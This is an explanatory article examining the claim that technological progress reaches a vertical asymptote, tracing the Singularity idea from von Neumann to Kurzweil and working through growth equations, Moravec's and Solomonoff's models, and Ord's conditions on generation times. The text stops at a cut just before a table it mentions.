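# Exponential technological growth and the claim that innovation approaches a vertical asymptote

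## What the claim says and where it came from

The claim that innovation approaches a vertical asymptote is a forecast that technology as a whole will advance faster and faster, at a pace that exceeds any finite limit as a particular date approaches. The asymptote is that date, which the curve of innovation gets ever closer to but never reaches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a forecast of this kind, although his own claim is weaker than the phrase suggests. He and most other writers on the subject call the expected event "the Singularity". The technologies at issue are genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, together abbreviated as GNR. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) includes artificial intelligence under robotics.

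Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Each GNR field improves exponentially, that is, by a roughly constant percentage a year.
2. Advances in one field speed up the others.
3. The overall rate of innovation therefore rises.
4. It goes on rising until the curve is vertical.

Any of these can be false even if the ones before it are true. Researchers can determine whether a field improves exponentially by picking a quantity, such as calculations per second per dollar, and checking whether it doubles at regular intervals. It is harder to show that fields speed each other up. That takes evidence that, for example, better computers made genetics improve faster than it otherwise would have, and showing that both fields improved over the same period is not enough.

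The "rate" of progress can mean its speed or its percentage growth per year, so "progress is accelerating" can mean that either one is rising. A quantity that grows by a steady 7% a year adds more each year, so its speed rises while its percentage rate stays constant. A rising percentage rate is necessary for a vertical asymptote but not sufficient, because the rate must grow without limit before a fixed date. Fields that speed one another up might produce such growth if the effect is strong enough, but they might equally well settle at a somewhat higher constant percentage rate.

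### From von Neumann to GNR

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute written after von Neumann's death in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark includes no curve or date. Kurzweil takes its phrase "ever accelerating progress" to mean exponential progress, which is more than the words support. A dropped stone also accelerates, but the distance it falls does not grow exponentially.

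The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". This process requires only machine intelligence, not genetics or nanotechnology. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

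The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the term "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that such intelligence would cause the singularity, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human intellect. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge thought would lead only to a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also said the forecast could fail if engineers proved unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Hardware would then level off early in the twenty-first century, leaving very powerful machines without a singularity.

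*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warns about the three GNR fields together. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998. He grouped the fields because robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could all copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do enormous damage. Growth is a secondary topic in the essay. Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to run into physical limits around 2010, until advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that computing could keep up the pace for another thirty years. Machines would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is ordinary exponential growth with one doubling every eighteen months. Joy thought that combining this computing power with genetics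 and the physical sciences would create a power to redesign the world, but he did not estimate how much it would speed up innovation.

That part of the argument comes from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). His law rests on two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of technology produces methods that are used to build the next, as when engineers use computer-aided design to develop new computers. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil concluded that growth is often "double exponential", meaning that the percentage rate also rises exponentially. As evidence, he reported that computing speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He put the loops into equations and added that when one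 method is exhausted, another takes its place. He also held that computing alone would not bring about the Singularity, which would need the "myriad synergies" among many technological revolutions. This completed the GNR argument, which James Bell retold in a popular article in 2003.

### Shapes of growth

A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it increases per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Under exponential growth, both stay constant. At 7.2% a year, for example, a quantity doubles every ten years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate climbs without limit as a fixed date approaches, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at that date. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off below a ceiling. The table shows one example of each, all with the same starting value.

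| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbola (asymptote at year 50) | S-curve (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 49 | 29.9 | 50 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 32 | no value | 24.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 91.2 |

The hyperbola here is 50/(50 − t), where t is the year. It is the lowest of the three curves for most of the period and overtakes the exponential only around year 48. Its growth rate distinguishes it earlier, rising from 2% a year at the start to 10% in year 40 and 100% in year 49. The exponential, unlike the hyperbola, has a finite value at every date. With data only up to year 20, the S-curve would be very hard to distinguish from the exponential.

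These differences are easier to see on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A hyperbola and a double exponential both bend upwards, while an S-curve bends towards the horizontal. An upward bend means that the percentage growth rate is rising, but it does not mean that there is an asymptote, because a double exponential has a finite value at every date.

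An exponential curve has no point where it turns sharply upwards, though it seems to have one when drawn on ordinary axes. Kurzweil calls this turn the "knee of the curve", marks it on a graph, and writes that technology is beginning to reach it. Its apparent position depends on where the drawing ends. If the exponential in the table is drawn from year 0 to year 100, with 1,024 at the top of the page, it stays within the bottom twentieth of the page until about year 57 and then appears to take off. If the drawing extends to year 200, the top of the page is about a million, and the apparent take-off moves to about year 157. Year 100 is now at only a thousandth of the full height. Wherever the drawing ends, the "knee" is about 43 years before the end. This happens because an exponential multiplies by the same factor in every interval of the same length, so sliding the curve sideways has the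 same effect as stretching it vertically. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line.

Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable. This could be defended, since people notice a quantity when it passes a level that matters to them. His example is a lake whose owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water, and returns a few weeks and seven doublings later to find the whole surface covered and his fish dead. The owner missed a real threshold, but the size of the lake both set that threshold and ended the growth, so the parable describes something closer to an S-curve. A threshold for technology, such as machines that match human intelligence, may well exist, but the shape of an exponential is not evidence for one.

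### "Nearly vertical"

Kurzweil claims that progress will become extremely fast but stay finite. In 2001 he described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and added that, mathematically, there is no rupture and growth rates "remain finite". He repeated the point in 2005, writing that before the middle of the century growth will be so steep "as to appear essentially vertical", at least to people without technological enhancement. He also described finite progress beyond that point, arguing that scientists who thought a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the estimate holds if thinking time is the only limit on progress.

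Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion between exponential growth and a vertical asymptote. His 2005 book explains the word "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, a hyperbola that exceeds every finite value as x approaches zero, but the growth he predicts is not hyperbolic. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) instead traces the metaphor to black holes, where an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon. Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the Singularity, and none of these requires an infinite quantity.

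Other writers have used the word for very different things. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating change, where he places Kurzweil
- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- Good's intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, which he credits to Vinge
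- a transition to a new form of organisation, for instance from humanity to its successors
- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
- the inflexion point of an S-curve, where acceleration gives way to deceleration
- infinite progress, a rate that goes to infinity in finite time

The word "singularity" is also used for an inflexion point, which is close to the opposite of an asymptote. Sandberg remarks that "few, if any" hold infinite progress to be plausible. The one possible exception he mentions is Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which places an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Sandberg regrets the word because it leads people to assume that a mathematical infinity is involved and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. His complaint is fair, because the objection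 that nothing real becomes infinite is a good one against a literal asymptote but does not refute Kurzweil's own thesis. The distinction also works against enthusiasts, because decades of regular doubling in a field do not support the claim of a vertical asymptote.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure requires only plain exponential growth. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the year-2000 rate, and the first hundred years' worth will take only 25 calendar years.

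The sum is easy to check. If the rate is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every ten years, it stands at 2^(t/10) after t years, and the progress accumulated by then is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1).

For t = 100 this comes to about 14,800 years, and the total passes 100 after about 30 years. Both results are somewhat less dramatic than Kurzweil's. His figures can be reproduced by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches only at its end: 20 years of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second, and so on, for a total of 20,460, with the first hundred complete after exactly 25 years. The same method gives just under 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, which agrees with the figure in his 2005 book. His use of this method is inferred from the match. He also believed that the doubling time was getting shorter, which would raise the total. Either way the discrepancy is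 small, since at this pace the total grows from 14,800 to 20,460 in less than five years.

The total for the century depends much more on the assumed ten-year doubling than on the method of counting. If the doubling time were twenty years, the century would bring about 900 years of progress. No instrument measures a "year of progress", and Kurzweil estimates the ten-year doubling from the shrinking intervals between what he regards as major changes of technique.

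The sum also has no asymptote. Extended to the year 2200, it gives about 15 million years of progress, which is huge but finite. Kurzweil's other description of the trend can mislead. He wrote in 2005 that the twenty years of progress made in the twentieth century would be repeated in fourteen years and then again in seven. A reader who continued the halving, to three and a half years and then one and three-quarters, would find that the periods add up to 28 years and that progress becomes infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These periods keep shrinking, but so slowly that their total grows without limit, and progress remains finite at every date.

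## Which growth equations reach infinity in finite time

Whether shrinking periods of progress add up to a finite date depends on how strongly technology speeds up its own growth. Economists usually express this with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent r is the returns parameter. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so the speed rises by 41% if r is 0.5, doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Better tools raise r by making research faster, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers r.

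### The power law and its solutions

For every r except 1, the solution is

A(t) = [A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

where A0 is the level at the start. For r = 1 it is the exponential A0·e^(kt).

If r is below 1, the bracket grows (or, for r = 0.5, A grows as the square of time), and in the long run any exponential overtakes the result. If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks steadily and the exponent outside it is negative, so A is one divided by a power of a number that is heading for zero. The bracket reaches zero at

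t* = A0^(1−r) / ((r−1)k)

and the curve has its vertical asymptote there. The table applies these formulas to a technology that starts at a level of 1 and grows at an initial rate of 7% a year (k = 0.07).

| r | A(t) | Level after 50 years | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.035t)² | 7.6 | none |
| 0.9 | (1 + 0.007t)^10 | 20 | none |
| 1 | e^(0.07t) | 33 | none |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − 0.007t)^10 | 74 | year 143 |
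| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.035t)² | no value | year 28.6 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.07t) | no value | year 14.3 |

With r = 1, every doubling takes 9.9 years, so growth never reaches a vertical asymptote. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 7.1 years, the next 3.6 and the next 1.8, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is 14.3 years. With r = 1.1, the first doubling takes 9.6 years and each later one is only 6.7% shorter than the one before. Growth still reaches an asymptote, because doubling times that shrink by a fixed proportion have a finite sum.

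Small differences in r therefore matter a great deal. In year 143, when the curve for r = 1.1 reaches infinity, the exponential is at about 22,000 and the curve for r = 0.9 is at about 1,000. But the early part of a curve may give little indication that it will reach infinity. With r = 1.01, the asymptote is more than 1,400 years away, and after 50 years the level is 35, compared with 33 for the exponential. Few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect that difference.

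The formula for t* is simpler when written with the present growth rate, g: t* = 1/((r−1)g). Researchers can estimate g from recent data, but to find r they must also know how g changes as the technology improves. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used r = 2 for the period after AI takes over its own development. He measured AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and put human intelligence at 100 times the current level of AI. On these assumptions, people need ten years to bring AI to human level, and AI reaches infinity 2.2 years later, around 2030. He regarded this date as a lower bound. With the same growth rate at the handover, the 2.2 years would become 22 if r were 1.1 and 216 if r were 1.01.

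### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil put his law of accelerating returns into equations in 2001 and revised them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In these equations, V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. He assumed that computer power is proportional to knowledge:

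V = c1W

He also assumed that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computer power:

dW/dt = c2V

Together these give dW/dt = c1c2W, the power law with r = 1. Knowledge and computer power both grow exponentially at the rate c1c2. In this model, using better computers to help design better computers produces growth at a constant percentage rate.

To make the rate rise, Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, and let it grow exponentially:

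N = c3·e^(c4t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and computer power, so dW/dt = c2NV = c1c2c3·e^(c4t)·W. Its percentage growth rate is c1c2c3·e^(c4t), which rises exponentially. If W0 is the knowledge at the start, the solution is

W = W0·exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. (The appendix omits the −1, which changes only the constant in front.)

All of the extra acceleration comes from N, and Kurzweil assumed the growth of N without deriving it. In his equations, spending rises at the rate c4 whatever happens to the technology, but in his verbal account it rises because the technology has become more cost-effective. Sandberg noticed this mismatch and pointed out that an asymptote would appear if spending responded to knowledge. If N is proportional to W^b, then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+b), and r is above 1 for any positive b. This is a natural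 way to write Kurzweil's second loop, and it leads to the infinity he denies. Sandberg's claim that any positive feedback would produce an asymptote is slightly too strong, since spending that rose with the logarithm of W would produce only a double exponential.

His data raise another difficulty. Kurzweil fitted this curve to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century:

log10(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

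This curve gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, fairly close to those he reported. Its growth rate rises by 1.2% a year, and in his model spending must grow at the same rate. He put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. If they had grown by 1.2% a year, they would already have been about $280 billion in 1900, when the computers on his chart were the electromechanical calculators of the US census. Spending must have grown much faster. Either the extra money bought far less progress than in his model, or something else shaped the curve.

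The 2001 essay also contains a mathematical slip. Its general formula for the model with spending is (C^(at))^(bt), which Kurzweil called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C^(abt²). Its growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential doubles at regular intervals. In the 2001 formula, the rate doubles between year 10 and year 20, but the next doubling takes until year 40 and the one after that until year 80. Sandberg repeated the t² form and also called it a double exponential. The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts for computing, which match the fitted curve, and the 2005 appendix corrects it.

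### Moravec's equations and the three-way exchange

A small change to Kurzweil's model produces an asymptote. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this two years before Kurzweil's essay, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies the speed of computers (V), so that V = e^W. If people do the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a pace proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W and both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. If people and computers both do research, dW/dt = 1 + V, and knowledge rises in a straight line for a long time before it bends upwards, but it still reaches infinity at a finite date.

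Kurzweil agreed with the idea behind V = e^W, that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. His examples included a better type of circuit and a faster algorithm. He called his own V = c1W "conservative" because it leaves out this multiplication. That word understates the difference, since including the multiplication changes his model's growth from an exponential to a curve with a vertical asymptote.

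Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic because new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete, and a larger stock of knowledge may take more computing to search. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^√W, and the asymptote remained. It disappeared when he set V = W, which gives exponential growth. He then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W². Including human researchers gives dW/dt = W² + 1, and the solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. This surprised him because he had expected the range between V = W and V = W² to be tame. He could not solve the cases in between and guessed, perhaps as a joke, that growth would become "non-computably rapid" just before an asymptote appeared.

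Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil went on to discuss exponents between 1 and 2. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave the solution for all of them. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and started from a level of 1 with k = 1, which gives

x(t) = (n/(n−t))^n

with an asymptote at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10. As the exponent approaches 1, the asymptote moves away towards infinity and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential. Every exponent above 1 has an asymptote, so the power law leaves no room for growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

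In an exchange that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued that it is hard to justify in theory why knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to knowledge raised to a power above 1. He thought one could justify a rate proportional to the size of a network times the logarithm of its size. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because he considered infinite information unlikely.

### Kurzweil's reasons for rejecting the asymptote

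The 2005 appendix develops this choice. Kurzweil first derived an asymptote for dW/dt = C^W with C above 1, then noted that "even the modest" W² has one, and then extended the result to W^a for every a above 1. He rejected all of these in favour of

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The solution that starts at W = 1 is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential. Kurzweil's printed solution, exp(e^t), solves the equation whose right-hand side is W ln W alone, but the two solutions differ only by a constant factor.

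One of his reasons is that knowledge can hardly become infinite when matter and energy appear to be finite. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise expected the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But finite resources also count against extending Kurzweil's equation indefinitely, because a double exponential too exceeds any finite limit. If knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 7% a year, Kurzweil's equation takes it past 10^50 in 68 years, while an exponential needs about 1,650 years.

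Kurzweil also argued that the trends so far match a double exponential. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals in information technology, independently supports the acceleration in computing. It reports that performance per unit of price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics and every year from 1985.

 

However, the growth rate rises in hyperbolic growth as well as in a double exponential, and in hyperbolic growth the doubling time falls to zero in a straight line. Kurzweil's doubling times of three years, two years and one year, plotted at the middle of their periods, lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2035. The matching hyperbola has r = 1.04. Over the twentieth century, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 10^14.2 on this hyperbola and 10^14.4 on Kurzweil's double exponential. The data he cited in 2001 therefore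 fit a curve with an asymptote about as well as the curve he preferred. The two curves differ clearly only later. For 2025, the double exponential gives a doubling time of 11 months and the hyperbola gives 3.5 months.

The acceleration is also unlikely to be general. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies as evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term, which is plain exponential growth. Kurzweil's computing curve covers several successive technologies, so both findings can be right if the switches between technologies caused the acceleration. Hutter also warns about how Kurzweil selected the data for his plots, a criticism he credits to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

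Kurzweil's remaining reason is the network effect. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil considered this too high, because doubling the internet makes it more valuable to him but not twice as valuable. He proposed n log n instead. His observation counts against n², but it is equally compatible with n^1.5, under which doubling the network raises its value to each user by 41%. A growth equation with that exponent has a vertical asymptote. Kurzweil also does not explain why the speed at which knowledge grows should follow the same formula as the value of a network.

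### A test for any growth equation

Powers and logarithms are special cases of dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of the present level. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives a test that covers them all. At level A, technology rises by f(A) per unit of time, so a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

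t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to ∞

The curve has a vertical asymptote if and only if this integral is finite and f is positive at every level from A0 upwards. If f falls to zero at some level, growth stops there. Mathematicians call this finite-integral requirement the Osgood condition. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) includes a proof that it is necessary and sufficient for a related class of equations. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral is finite only when r is above 1, and it then equals the t* given earlier.

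Growth at the rate A ln A does not reach infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which grows without limit, though so slowly that it is only 5.4 when A is 10^100. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A squares itself at equal intervals. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and no finite number of squarings makes it infinite. A must start above 1, because ln 1 is zero and growth would otherwise never begin. The additional W in Kurzweil's equation allows growth to start from W = 1.

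With the slightly stronger function A(ln A)², growth reaches infinity in finite time, because the integral of the function's reciprocal from A0 to infinity is 1/ln A0, which is finite for any starting level above 1. The same happens with any power of the logarithm above 1. By contrast, A ln A ln(ln A) produces a triple exponential, which has no asymptote, and multiplying by further nested logarithms makes growth faster without creating one. Kendiukhov notes that no single function marks the boundary. Kurzweil's conclusion that growth stays finite thus depends on the exact power of a logarithm, which nobody could determine from records of technological progress.

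Ord nevertheless considers A ln A plausible in some circumstances. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the total number because they learn a little from one another's work. This is close to Kurzweil's network argument. Ord also points out that the range between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow in equations of this kind, and that duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider when each round of improvement takes time.

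The same progress can look fast on one scale and steady on another, but if A reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. An asymptote disappears only on a scale that has a maximum, such as reliability. In Ord's example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite, which means only that its reliability has reached 100%.

### Using a model that eventually fails

Some economists have rejected models simply for having an asymptote. Sandberg describes an argument by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who required that knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor have been zero at a finite past date. In the power law, an r above 1 breaks the first rule and an r below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth, where r equals 1, satisfies both. Sandberg replied that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also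 contains infinities, and physicists still use it where it works.

A worked example supports him. Multiplying the growth at each moment of the table's r = 1.5 curve by (1 − A/1,000,000) adds a ceiling at a million times the starting level, so the curve never reaches infinity. Yet the original hyperbola stays within about 2% of this capped curve until technology has improved ten-thousandfold, three and a half months before the supposed asymptote at t*. A forecaster who used the hyperbola would be right for 28 years and badly wrong soon afterwards. The date t* would still be a useful sign of when some other influence had to take over.

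A good fit over a limited period is weak evidence for an asymptote, because an exponential may fit almost as well. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) compares an exponential with a curve that has an asymptote, using measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. The two fits were almost indistinguishable for both 1850–1954 and 1959–2009. The fit to the earlier period put the asymptote in 2304, and the fit to the later one put it in 2132. Hyperbolic growth can also look exponential if there is enough random variation, as Kendiukhov found by adding such variation to simulations. The explosion came after about 26 periods in one run and 180 in another, and in some runs it had not come after 200.

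Even perfect data on past growth could not settle whether there is an asymptote, because the integral test depends on f at every level up to infinity. Growth could follow A² until technology is a million times better and then become proportional to A. There would then be no asymptote, even if the earlier record matched a hyperbola exactly. Ord therefore treats a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an asymptote, and would also look at whether r is rising or falling.

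## How the time taken by each round of improvement limits growth

An improvement in technology takes time to speed up research. A faster chip cannot help chip designers until someone has designed it, manufactured it and installed it in their computers. The generation time is the length of one round, from an improvement to the next one it makes possible. An equation such as dA/dt = kA^r leaves out this delay, so in it every gain in technology, however small, speeds up research immediately.

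Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often do not notice such short steps, and a continuous equation describes the sound well enough, but rounds of AI research can last months or years.

Long rounds can change the kind of growth as well as its speed. If a technology's level A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gain of A² arrives only at the end of each year, the level is 2 after one year, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the years after that. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, so the growth is double exponential, but the level is finite at every date.

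### Solomonoff's machine scientists

Growth in rounds can still reach an asymptote if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop that might shorten them. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and every two years if the community is twice as large. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, spending on computers enlarges the community. He wrote c for its size (1 at the start), x for computing power per dollar and R for the rate of spending:

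dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The constant 0.1733 is (ln 2)/4, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. Cheaper computing enlarges the community, which makes computing cheaper still, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away for R = 1, where one year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of the money it was 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it was 21.51 years away, less than five times as long as for R = 1.

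Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper by 2025. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million, and with spending of $10 million a year, growth would become infinite around 2036. This estimate covers only hardware. The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years. He did not expect growth to actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold between 2025 and 2036.

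In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI takes over all the research. The first doubling takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place. In a passage quoted in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same series and calculated that the Singularity would come in 2021.

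A continuous equation with the same starting rate, in which the growth rate is proportional to speed, reaches infinity after 2.9 years. This is sooner than in the series because each part of a doubling speeds up the work immediately, whereas the researchers in the series must complete a doubling before they benefit from it. In this example, the wait delays the asymptote by about thirteen months but does not remove it.

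### Ord's theorem

Ord's paper of August 2026 gives the exact conditions under which growth in rounds has an asymptote. Let T_n be the generation time of round n and ΔA_n the amount that this round adds to the technology. There is an asymptote if and only if

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second is the boundlessness condition.

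If the times taken by the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the technology is still at a finite level on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, the technology can never rise above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. But if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and the technology passes every finite level before then.

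Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth round, just over two years from the start, A has 620 digits. Yet there is no asymptote, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. It grows so slowly that more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years.

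In the second case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The infinitely many rounds take about 100.6 years in total, while their gains add up to infinity. A therefore has a vertical asymptote, although it rises by only about 69 in the first 50 years and by about 415 in the first 99. By year 50, the rounds are absurdly short, each lasting about 4 × 10^−23 seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross a large atomic nucleus.

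The slope of a curve is its rise divided by the time the rise takes, and a continuous equation contains only this ratio. Ord's theorem treats the rise and the time separately and shows that an asymptote depends mainly on the time. For an asymptote to occur, the time per round has to approach zero, but the gain per round can stay constant or even shrink slowly. If every round takes the same time, or if rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, there is no asymptote, no matter how much each round adds. Even if each round adds e^A, which produces a tower of exponentials that gains a level every round, the level of technology is finite at every date.

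Research projects overlap, and progress does not arrive in neatly separated generations. Ord allows for this with a continuous equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level of technology a time T earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed T, this equation has no vertical asymptote either. During any period of length T, progress depends only on levels the technology reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. Overlap therefore doesn't create an asymptote, provided that every improvement needs some minimum time before it can contribute to another.

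### How much faster each generation must be

In the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, each generation of computers is twice as fast as the one before, but speed can grow much more slowly than this and still produce an asymptote. Suppose the first round takes two years and every round requires the same amount of computing, so a machine ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds take only 3.3 years. If it is n times as fast, a million rounds take about 29 years, and the total time grows without limit.

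The threshold lies between n and n². Ord credits Moravec with finding it and states it in terms of generations: the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor that grows more quickly than

n × log n × log(log n) × …

where the product can include any number of further nested logarithms. A factor of n log n is too small, but n(log n)² is enough. The same borderline appears in the integral test for continuous equations.

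This threshold is so low that the assumption about computing matters more than the exact rate of improvement. In the online discussion *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one writer guesses that if Intel's engineers had computers far ahead of their time, Moore's law would speed up from a doubling every eighteen months to one every seventeen months, rather than every 1.8 months, because computing power does not limit their work. If a tenfold increase in computing speed saved only one month, about seventeen months of each round would not depend on computing speed, and even infinitely fast machines could not shorten the round below that.

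The guess comes from someone outside Intel and is about human engineers who use computers. In Solomonoff's scenario, computers do the engineering, so the thinking would speed up too. But the computers would still have to wait for factories to make the chips and for tests to finish.

### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He notes that feedback loops in AI vary widely in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

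*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) likewise distinguishes a software loop, whose main delay is training new models, from a chip-production loop, which has the longest delays because it requires new factories. AI might also shorten its own training, a possibility explored in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Ord notes that Eth and Davidson did not claim such improvements could continue forever, and he expects training time to reach a minimum.

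Suppose that no round in the series that adds up to four years can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and finish at year 3.75. After that, computing speed doubles every three months. At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, speed is 32 times its starting level. By year 10, after 29 doublings, it has risen by a factor of 2^29, or about 537 million. The table gives the results for other minimum times.

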